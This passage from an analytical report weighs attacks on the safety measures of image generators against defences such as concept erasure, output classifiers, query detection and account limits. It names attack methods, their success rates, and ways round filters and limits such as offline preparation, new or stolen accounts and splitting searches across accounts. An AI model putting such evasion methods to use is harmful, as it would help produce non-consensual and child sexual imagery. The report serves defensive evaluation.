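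To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up image editing applications as decoys. The decoys recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample of the results.

Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones (about 650, or 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of these, 95% targeted a woman. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 50, targeted a minor. Recognisable people such as celebrities were the subject of only 3.6% of all requests, so the famous cases give a misleading idea of who the victims are, although some of the unknown faces may have been AI-generated.

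Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the decoys as sexual, but it could also be too high. The decoys recorded no accounts or addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests. A person who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, which would count as a new request. People whose requests commercial editors forbid also have more reason to try an unfiltered application than people with innocent requests, who can choose from many polished commercial editors. The figure describes traffic to a few unfiltered applications and is weak evidence about image editing in general.

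The researchers also found written comparisons that score undressing services on price and on how well they preserve a person's face. Users seem to choose services by quality and price, and to give little thought to filters.

Abusers have automated some of the work without searching for prompts. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, earlier research by AI Forensics on a messaging service found people sharing prompts and building bots that generate abusive images inside group chats. These bots automate image generation, and their makers don't need to automate filter evasion if the underlying model has no filter.

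Some abusers go further and briefly train an open model on pictures of a subject or a particular person. This training is a form of optimisation, but it improves the likeness instead of defeating a safeguard. As with a prepared attack, the work is done once and the result can be reused. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on Hugging Face that their makers had designed for non-consensual sexual images. Hugging Face's own rules forbid such images, and it removed some but not all of the models after Transformer sent it the list.

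### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, publishes the most detailed figures on illegal AI images of children. News reports have quoted very different IWF figures for the same year, mostly because the figures measure different things.

| What the IWF counted | Period | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 2025 | 4,586 | Down about 35% on 2024 |
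| Videos | 2025 | 3,443 | Up from 13 in 2024 |
| Images and videos together | 2025 | 8,029 | Up 14% on 2024 |
| Reports that contained such material | 2025 | 491 | Up 154% on 2024 |
| Still images | First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Up 38% on all of 2025 |

The first figure comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and covers images realistic enough for British law to treat them as photographs. These images made up 1% of the 449,298 images of child sexual abuse that the charity recorded in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the number of videos and the combined total. An earlier release, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), counted 3,440 videos, which the charity later raised to 3,443.

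IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the 14% rise in the total. That implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of it still images, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a much larger rise of 154%, but in the number of reports, from 193 in 2024. One report can contain a single image or a large collection, and the average fell from about 36 images and videos per report in 2024 to about 16 in 2025.

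The IWF says on its site that it found more AI images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. News reports put the count at 6,310, an increase of about 40%. The 2025 figure for comparison is the 4,586 still images, not the combined total of 8,029. Per month, the charity found about 2.8 times as many images as in 2025 and about 1.8 times as many as in 2024.

These numbers also depend on what the analysts happen to find. With so few reports, one large collection can change a year's total considerably. The counts include only material the IWF confirmed as illegal, so they leave out anything it never saw.

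Children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe to be fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) covers a helpline through which young people can ask for nude or sexual pictures of themselves to be taken down. The helpline received 420 reports that included pictures the child believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The charity confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports involved illegal images. The figures include pictures altered with ordinary editing software. Children have only been able to mark a picture as fake since 2025, so some of the increase may come from growing use of that option.

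None of these figures shows how people made the pictures. The IWF doesn't divide its counts by model or service, and it is rarely possible to tell from a finished picture whether its maker used an unfiltered model, a copied prompt or an automated attack. IWF analysts have seen offenders train models on real abuse images, and have seen subscription services that let customers generate material of their own choosing. The IWF also says that single applications now do work that used to require several tools and some expertise. These observations point more to adapted models and purpose-built services than to attacks on mainstream generators, but the IWF gives no percentages for them.

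### Does attack research matter for misuse?

One view is that research on prompt attacks matters little to abusers while easier routes exist. The cases support this well. Grok's users got abusive images by asking for them, most of the leading open editing models complied with a plain request, and Mindgard's researchers got graphic pictures from ChatGPT with one simple prompt. Nobody who can do this has a reason to spend half an hour of computing to find a string of tokens. On this view, publishing a faster attack gives abusers almost no help, while it helps companies find faults in their systems.

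The Storm-2139 case weakens the argument that open models make attacks unnecessary. Free image models without filters were already easy to find in 2024, yet the group allegedly stole access to a commercial generator with safeguards, and its customers paid for it. They may have wanted better pictures, or preferred a simple form to setting up a model on their own computers. An open model can substitute for an attack only if it produces what the abuser wants with no more effort than the abuser is willing to make.

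Prompt attacks may matter more as easier ways to make abusive images are closed off, which governments are trying to do. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual sexual images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban is due to take effect on 2 December. According to the IWF's January release, the British government planned to outlaw undressing applications. It also planned to make it a crime to possess or supply models adapted to produce sexual images of children, or to write guides on exploiting legitimate AI tools for that purpose. Platforms could also do more. In August 2026, AI Forensics tested a prototype that automatically checks whether an application on Hugging Face can produce non-consensual sexual images, and reported that it worked.

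How much these measures would increase demand for attacks depends on who loses access. People with some technical skill would lose little, because anyone who has already downloaded an open model keeps it whatever the law or the platform does. The measures would affect people who rely on ready-made browser applications, who are also the least likely to run a research team's code. They would need someone to package an attack for them, as Storm-2139 packaged stolen access. A published attack would then be dangerous mainly as a component of a paid service, in which one skilled person's work could serve thousands of customers.

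For now, the first view fits the evidence better, particularly for sexual pictures of private individuals, which people already make in large numbers with unfiltered tools. The second view is a forecast, and it depends on whether the closures affect open models themselves or only the websites that make them convenient to use.

The evidence is also incomplete in a way that favours the first view. A successful automated attack would leave little evidence, because the picture would look like any other picture and a prompt reworded by a language model would look like any other prompt. An offline search leaves no trace at the service. A search that queries the service leaves refused requests, but only the company can see them, and companies seldom publish such records. The known cases came to light because people posted the pictures or prompts online, or because Microsoft went to court.

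The absence of known cases is some evidence, though weak, that automated attacks are rare. Journalists and researchers have spent a good deal of time in the forums and chat groups where abusers trade advice, and have reported finding prompts, bots, adapted models and stolen access. If programs that search for prompts were popular, someone would probably have been selling one there. This reasoning applies less to small groups or individuals who keep their methods to themselves.

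## Defences and what they add to the cost of an attack

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker still gets through, because it can make each forbidden picture cost more. Changing the model's weights lowers the attack's success rate, so the attacker pays for more failed attempts. A filter forces the attacker to send more queries, and a limit on accounts adds a separate expense. A defence may also use more computing time, make pictures worse or cause the service to refuse permitted requests.

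### Putting the attack inside the training

Ordinary concept erasure trains a model to ignore a subject's plain name, and attacks such as UnlearnDiffAtk then find other inputs that bring the subject back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made an attack part of the erasure process. Most of them had also worked on UnlearnDiffAtk. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two steps:

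attack: choose the input c that minimises A(θ, c)

defence: change the weights θ to lower E(θ, c) + γ × K(θ)

A is the attack's error, which is low when the model draws the erased subject. E measures how much the model responds to c, the input that the attack has just found. K measures how far the model's noise estimates for ordinary prompts have drifted from the original model's, and γ is the weight on that drift.

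The table gives the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here is the distance between the model's pictures and real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Part of the model changed | UnlearnDiffAtk success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with attacks, without K | Denoising network | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 65% | 19.9 |
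| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Adding attacks to the training made the model harder to attack but noticeably worsened its ordinary pictures. The term K restored most of the quality but removed most of the protection. The researchers got a good result on both only when they trained the text encoder instead of the denoising network. The 4% for ESD on the text encoder is not a good result, because that model draws everything badly, which also makes it hard to attack.

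The attack takes up most of the training time. With 30 attack steps, each round of training took 78.6 seconds on an RTX A6000, so the full 1,000 rounds would take about 22 hours. With a single attack step, a round took 12.1 seconds, and all 1,000 would take less than three and a half hours. Each attack step therefore added about 2.3 seconds, and the 30 steps together accounted for nearly 90% of the longer time. Doubling the speed of the 30-step attack would cut this defence's training time by more than 40%.

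Using fewer steps also saves time, but it weakens the defence. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 41 of the 142 test prompts (29%) against the one-step version, instead of 30 (21%). According to *R.A.C.E* (2024), existing attacks also took too much computing time to fit easily into training for RACE, a similar method. RACE therefore attacks a single denoising step, which was still enough to bring erased subjects back.

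The defender's total of 22 hours of computing equals the time needed to attack only about 50 prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk, which took 26.3 minutes per prompt on the same type of card. If that time per prompt stayed the same, the attacker's computing time per success would rise from 36 minutes on ESD to about two hours on AdvUnlearn. The true rise is probably larger, because failed runs take longer than successful ones.

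A defender can also train a text encoder once and reuse it in several models, much as an attacker reuses a learned embedding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the text encoder they had trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three related models without further training. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 96% to 16% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83% to 43% on Protogen, and from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper.

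The denoising network in a model treated with AdvUnlearn can still draw the erased subject. Anyone with the model's files could put the original text encoder back, so AdvUnlearn suits a company that runs the model on its own servers much better than one that publishes it.

### A weak test makes a defence look strong

UnlearnDiffAtk has low success rates against AdvUnlearn partly because it can use only real tokens. In the developers' tests, CCE, which learns a free embedding, brought back nudity for 39% of prompts, compared with 21% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The rates were 48% and 14% for parachutes, and 44% and 8% for garbage trucks.

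Users of a text-only service can't enter embeddings, but they can enter ordinary tokens. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested AdvUnlearn with RECORD, an attack that produces such tokens. RECORD has the same goal as P4D, but it searches the prompt one position at a time instead of rounding to the nearest token. At each position, it tries real tokens and keeps a replacement only if it brings the two models' noise estimates closer together.

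The table gives the share of 500 images that showed the erased subject.

| Erased subject | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |
| Church | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| Garbage truck | 0.2% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 50.0% |
| Parachute | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 35.6% |
| Nudity | 38.4% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 39.2% |

A developer who tested the Van Gogh model with only the two older attacks would have concluded that they almost never work, but RECORD succeeded about 12 times as often on the same model.

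The nudity row doesn't support the same conclusion, since RECORD added less than one percentage point to the rate with no attack. The older attacks lowered the rate, which suggests they were working badly in this test. UnlearnDiffAtk also scored below the no-attack rate on several other erased models, so the comparison may overstate RECORD's lead over the other attacks. RECORD's results on the other four subjects don't depend on how well the other attacks worked, because the models drew those subjects less than 2% of the time without an attack.

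AdvUnlearn still increased the computation an attacker needed. RECORD tests up to about 80,000 replacement tokens for each prompt, and it needs the original model as well as the erased one. Beerens and colleagues ran it on an H100, a top data-centre card, and had only enough memory to process one image at a time. They list the heavy computation as one of the method's weaknesses.

Optimising the whole prompt embedding, without restricting it to tokens, restored churches for 100% of images and nudity for 98.6%, but parachutes for only 46.6%. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network still responds to the original embeddings, and an embedding that restores the concept must exist.

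### STEREO

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that also holds up against learned embeddings. The first stage uses adversarial training only to search thoroughly for the model's weaknesses. The second stage erases the subject in a single round of training, using other concepts as anchors so that the model's remaining abilities change as little as possible.

*BARRIER* (2026) compares STEREO with AdvUnlearn on nudity. In this table, CLIP measures the similarity between ordinary prompts and their pictures, so higher is better.

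| Model | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 90% | 95% | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 36% | 43% | 86% | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 3% | 66% | 15.8 | 29.3 |
| STEREO | 2% | 4% | 4% | 15.7 | 30.2 |

AdvUnlearn did slightly better than STEREO against the two text attacks, but STEREO did much better against CCE. The comparison is more believable than most because *BARRIER* proposes a competing method and reports that it did worse than STEREO on all three attacks.

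STEREO's pictures were somewhat worse than the original model's but no worse than AdvUnlearn's. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a competing method, says that STEREO resists CCE but reduces image quality. *SuMa* concentrates on erasing narrow subjects, for example by making a model draw a different kind of truck instead of a garbage truck. Erasing such a subject can easily damage the model's ability to draw closely related ones. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of damage, for example by checking whether a model that has lost Mickey Mouse can still draw related characters. It also measures the time, memory and storage that erasure needs. None of the seven methods it compared, which didn't include AdvUnlearn or STEREO, was best on every measure.

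SubAttack, a newer attack, has done better against STEREO than CCE did. In a test by Chen and colleagues, it restored nudity 22% of the time.

Deng, Li and colleagues argue in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) that even blocking every prompt attack wouldn't show that a model has lost the subject. They bypass the text prompt and give the denoising network a partly noised representation that already contains information about the subject. Models that had blocked adversarial prompts could still complete the picture. The objection is that the network receives part of the answer, just as RECALL's reference picture of a parachute already contained one. The audit matters little for a service that accepts only text, but more for one that lets users upload pictures to edit.

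### SubDefense: removing the directions an attack has found

Chen and colleagues' defence, SubDefense, takes the directions that SubAttack learns and deletes them from the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

v′ = v − [(v · u₁)u₁ + (v · u₂)u₂ + … + (v · uₙ)uₙ]

Here v is a token's embedding, and u₁ to uₙ are the directions SubAttack found, scaled to length 1. Each product v · u measures how much of that direction the embedding contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. The defence needs no retraining and works on any erased model whose vocabulary the defender can edit.

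The researchers removed 100 directions from an ESD model and then reran each attack from scratch, which is a fairer test than replaying prompts the defence had already seen. The next table adds the computing time per success, calculated from the average times in their main comparison, assuming the defence didn't change them.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Computing per success before | After |
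|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51% | 5% | 30 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| SubAttack | 98% | 42% | 56 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| CCE | 85% | 76% | 13 seconds | 15 seconds |

With SubDefense, UnlearnDiffAtk, the slowest of the three attacks, takes 11 times as long, while CCE, the fastest, takes only 12% longer. An attacker who is free to choose will use CCE and lose little time to the defence. If the attacker needs a prompt that someone can type, only UnlearnDiffAtk works, and the increase to 5.5 hours is a serious obstacle.

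The result for CCE also makes the defence look stronger than it is. CCE's embedding isn't in the vocabulary, so editing the vocabulary doesn't affect it. The researchers had to remove the 100 directions from the attacker's embedding as well. A company that controls the software could do this to any embedding a user supplies, but an attacker who runs the model on their own computer could skip this step.

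Removing more directions works better against CCE but makes pictures match ordinary prompts less closely. CCE's success fell to 18% with 350 directions removed and to 9% with 390. The similarity between ordinary prompts and their pictures was 30.1 before the defence, 29.6 with 100 directions removed and 24.7 with 350. A token's embedding has 768 numbers, so removing 350 directions discards almost half of the space in which the model represents words. QF-Attack, which is designed to spoil pictures, lowered a similar score by about seven points in its developers' test, not much more than the drop of over five points caused by removing 350 directions.

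The fall in UnlearnDiffAtk's success from 51% to 5% depends on the test prompts, which all name the subject. On the I2P prompts, which often only hint at it, the same defence cut the attack's success from 74% to 41%, because deleting words has less effect on prompts that never used them.

SubDefense affected other subjects unevenly. After the researchers removed 20 directions for Van Gogh, the model's pictures matched Cézanne prompts slightly better than before, but they matched Monet prompts less well, and the drop was more than half as large as the drop for Van Gogh prompts. An average over many everyday prompts would hide these differences.

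SubDefense takes longer to prepare than the attack it is based on. Learning one direction took about 488 seconds on an A40, so 100 directions would take about 13.6 hours, whereas the attacker needs only five directions and 43 minutes. However, the defender does this only once per subject and model, and the defence then applies to every attacker. It can also be combined with other defences. Adding it to STEREO, with only 20 directions removed, lowered SubAttack's success rate from 22% to 7%. These rates are consistent with 13 and 4 successes in 60 tries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

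### Checks around the model

A company that runs its own generator can check requests and images instead of relying on erasure. OpenAI's April 2026 safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes classifiers that can block a request before it reaches the image model. A language model trained to reason about safety then checks any uploaded pictures, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI built on these safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and added others for new risks.

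Text checks take little compute and stop many unreadable prompts, as they did in Zeng and colleagues' test. They are much less effective against fluent prompts written by a language model, so the service also needs to check the generated image.

Extra checks delay every user. If a new check adds one second to each query, an attacker who sends 25 queries one after another loses 25 seconds, which would hardly deter them. At 4 billion images a week, OpenAI's users would together wait an extra 127 years each week. A service can check the prompt while it starts generating the image, but it can't check the finished image until generation ends.

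A service can instead check the picture while the generator is still making it. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reports that stopping an unsafe request partway through cut the median time by 62% on Z-Image, an open generator. Only stopped requests save time, so a service that stopped 1% of its requests would reduce its total computing by about 0.6%. The method therefore mostly protects a company against paying for a flood of attacks. However, it can wrongly stop legitimate pictures. The developers adapted it with 200 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but it still stopped some similar harmless prompts, particularly on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

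*InGuard* (2026) works inside the generator. It grades each prompt from the text encoder's output, alters the embeddings of risky prompts, and examines an early estimate of the finished picture. On five open models it reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, at least as good as a guard outside the generator, and disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less. The developers derived the test prompts from real images, so the safety rate is weak evidence of how well the guard would block a program that searches for prompts it misses.

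Wrongful refusals of clearly harmless requests are now rare. In *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write prompts for ordinary tasks, only one generator refused anything, and it refused 5 of 7,200 prompts. Wrongful refusals mostly affect people whose work comes close to what the rules prohibit, such as horror artists and medical illustrators. OpenAI's 2025 test is a better guide to their experience. In that test, a stricter system more than doubled wrongful refusals of borderline requests.

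### What a refusal gives away

Search attacks use information from refusals, so a service might do better to reveal less. *API Issue* quotes a detailed GPT-Image-2 error message, which a developer posted on OpenAI's forum when complaining about wrongly blocked requests. The message included the category of the violation and showed that the block happened at the output stage. Honest developers need this information to fix their requests, but an attacker could use it to decide whether to change the wording or the scene. However, attacks such as OptJail can get explanations from a public filter instead.

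A defence by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues returns a cleaned-up picture instead of refusing the prompt. It compares each prompt with groups of harmful and harmless examples rather than single forbidden phrases, and changes only the part of the picture that seems harmful. A user whose harmless request sets off a false alarm still gets most of the picture.

Returning a cleaned picture instead of a refusal removes the plain yes or no, but an attack can use the picture too. A program can score how closely it matches the original request, as SneakyPrompt does with any picture it receives, and treat a low score as a failed attempt. The change might even help an attack such as PLA, because two cleaned pictures, unlike two refusals, would usually get different scores. The company also has to generate and edit a picture for every request that it would otherwise have refused at almost no cost.

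### Detecting repeated requests

A service can also detect a search by its pattern, since a search sends many versions of the same request. Researchers first developed detectors for this pattern to protect image classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that the service stores an embedding of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

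A single near-copy of an earlier query could be a coincidence, so some detectors look for several. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a detector that raises an alarm when a query's average distance to several of the user's earlier queries falls below a limit.

Stateful detection is hard to use on an image generator because honest users also send many similar prompts. Someone who wants a better picture of a lighthouse may send 20 versions of the prompt in ten minutes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a similar problem with classifiers, where a series of stills from a security camera triggers the detector. It also describes a detector that flags accounts with many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. That should work against a search like SneakyPrompt's, whose results score just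 below the filter's threshold, while the lighthouse prompts would score far below it. But by the time an attacker's queries are that close to the boundary, the attack has nearly succeeded.

RPG-RT's prompts were much more alike than *RISE*'s, so a detector with a well-placed similarity threshold would catch many of RPG-RT's prompts but miss many of *RISE*'s. A program can also deliberately make its prompts less alike by working on several unrelated scenes in turn.

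### Closing accounts

Detection hinders an attacker more if the service also closes the account. There is little public evidence of how often this happens. Microsoft monitors its cloud customers for abuse, and some services surely suspend users, but companies rarely publish their thresholds for doing so.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the account closes after k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula gives an idea of what a limit on attempts could achieve.

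White Circle's success rates for nudity were 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, a well-defended service, and 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, a less well-defended one.

| Account closes after | p = 3.3% | p = 20.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts | 15% | 69% |
| 10 attempts | 29% | 90% |

The limit is useful on the first service but fairly weak on the second. A good filter and an account limit reinforce each other, because the limit matters most when each attempt is unlikely to work.

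The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. But prompts from one strategy tend to succeed or fail together, which would make a single account's chances worse than those in the table. Each attempt is one prompt sent three times, as in White Circle's tests, so five attempts take 15 requests. If the account closed after five requests, the chances would fall to 5% and 32%.

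A service is more likely to count refusals than attempts. This favours the attacker, because many failed attempts produce a harmless picture instead of a refusal. In OpenAI's test of its larger Images 2.5 model, the filters blocked 21.9% of attempts. At that rate, an account could send about 23 requests before its fifth refusal. At GPT-Image-2's success rate, those requests would have a 23% chance of producing a forbidden picture.

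Account limits add a term to the cost of an attack:

cost per success = (P/N + c + q × r + h + a/k) / s

Here a is the price of a new account and k is the number of prompts it can send before the service closes it. The other terms are still preparation per prompt, computing, query fees and the person's time, all divided by the success rate. An account that costs $5 and lasts for five prompts would add $1 per prompt, or about $30 per success at a 3.3% success rate and $5 at 20.7%. Fees for three pictures per prompt, at 10 cents each, would add about $9 and $1.50 per success. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* assumes that these fees are what limits an attacker's queries, but on such a service the accounts would cost more than three times as much as the fees.

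The table also assumes that the attacker already has working strategies. *RISE* needed 2,500 requests to find them, which would use up 167 accounts at 15 requests each and cost more than $800.

An attacker who prepares offline avoids most of this, because the service never sees the attempts that fail on the attacker's own computer. Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, consider repeated queries easy for a service to detect, so they train their attack on several open models and then adapt it to the real target with only a few queries. *Reason2Attack*'s prompts, also prepared on an open model, succeeded for 61% of sexual requests on DALL·E 3. If each attempt had a 61% chance of success, an attacker whose account was closed after five attempts would still get at least one forbidden picture 99% of the time.

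Shared prompts have a similar effect, because someone who copies a working prompt may never see a refusal. A group can also split a long search among its members so that none of them exceeds the limit. To detect a split search, the company would have to compare requests across accounts, which takes more computing and produces more false alarms, since unrelated people often ask for similar pictures.

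The simplest way around a limit is to open another account. A service can make this more expensive by asking for a phone number or a payment card, but some honest users will go elsewhere. Attackers who use stolen accounts, or stolen keys as in the Storm-2139 case, leave the victim to pay.

Strict limits also hurt innocent users. In OpenAI's test with everyday prompts, the system failed to fulfil 0.7% of permitted requests. If these failures were all refusals and occurred at random, someone who requested 1,000 pictures would get about seven refusals, and a rule that closed accounts after five would shut out 83% of such users.

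Ordinary users are much less likely to reach a limit of five refusals a day. At the same refusal rate, a user who makes 50 pictures in a day has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of five refusals. An attacker who wants to keep a single account would have to stop after four refusals each day, which would allow about 18 requests if the service blocked 21.9% of them. *RISE*'s 2,500-request search would then take about four and a half months instead of about three and a half hours, or less than two days with a hundred accounts.
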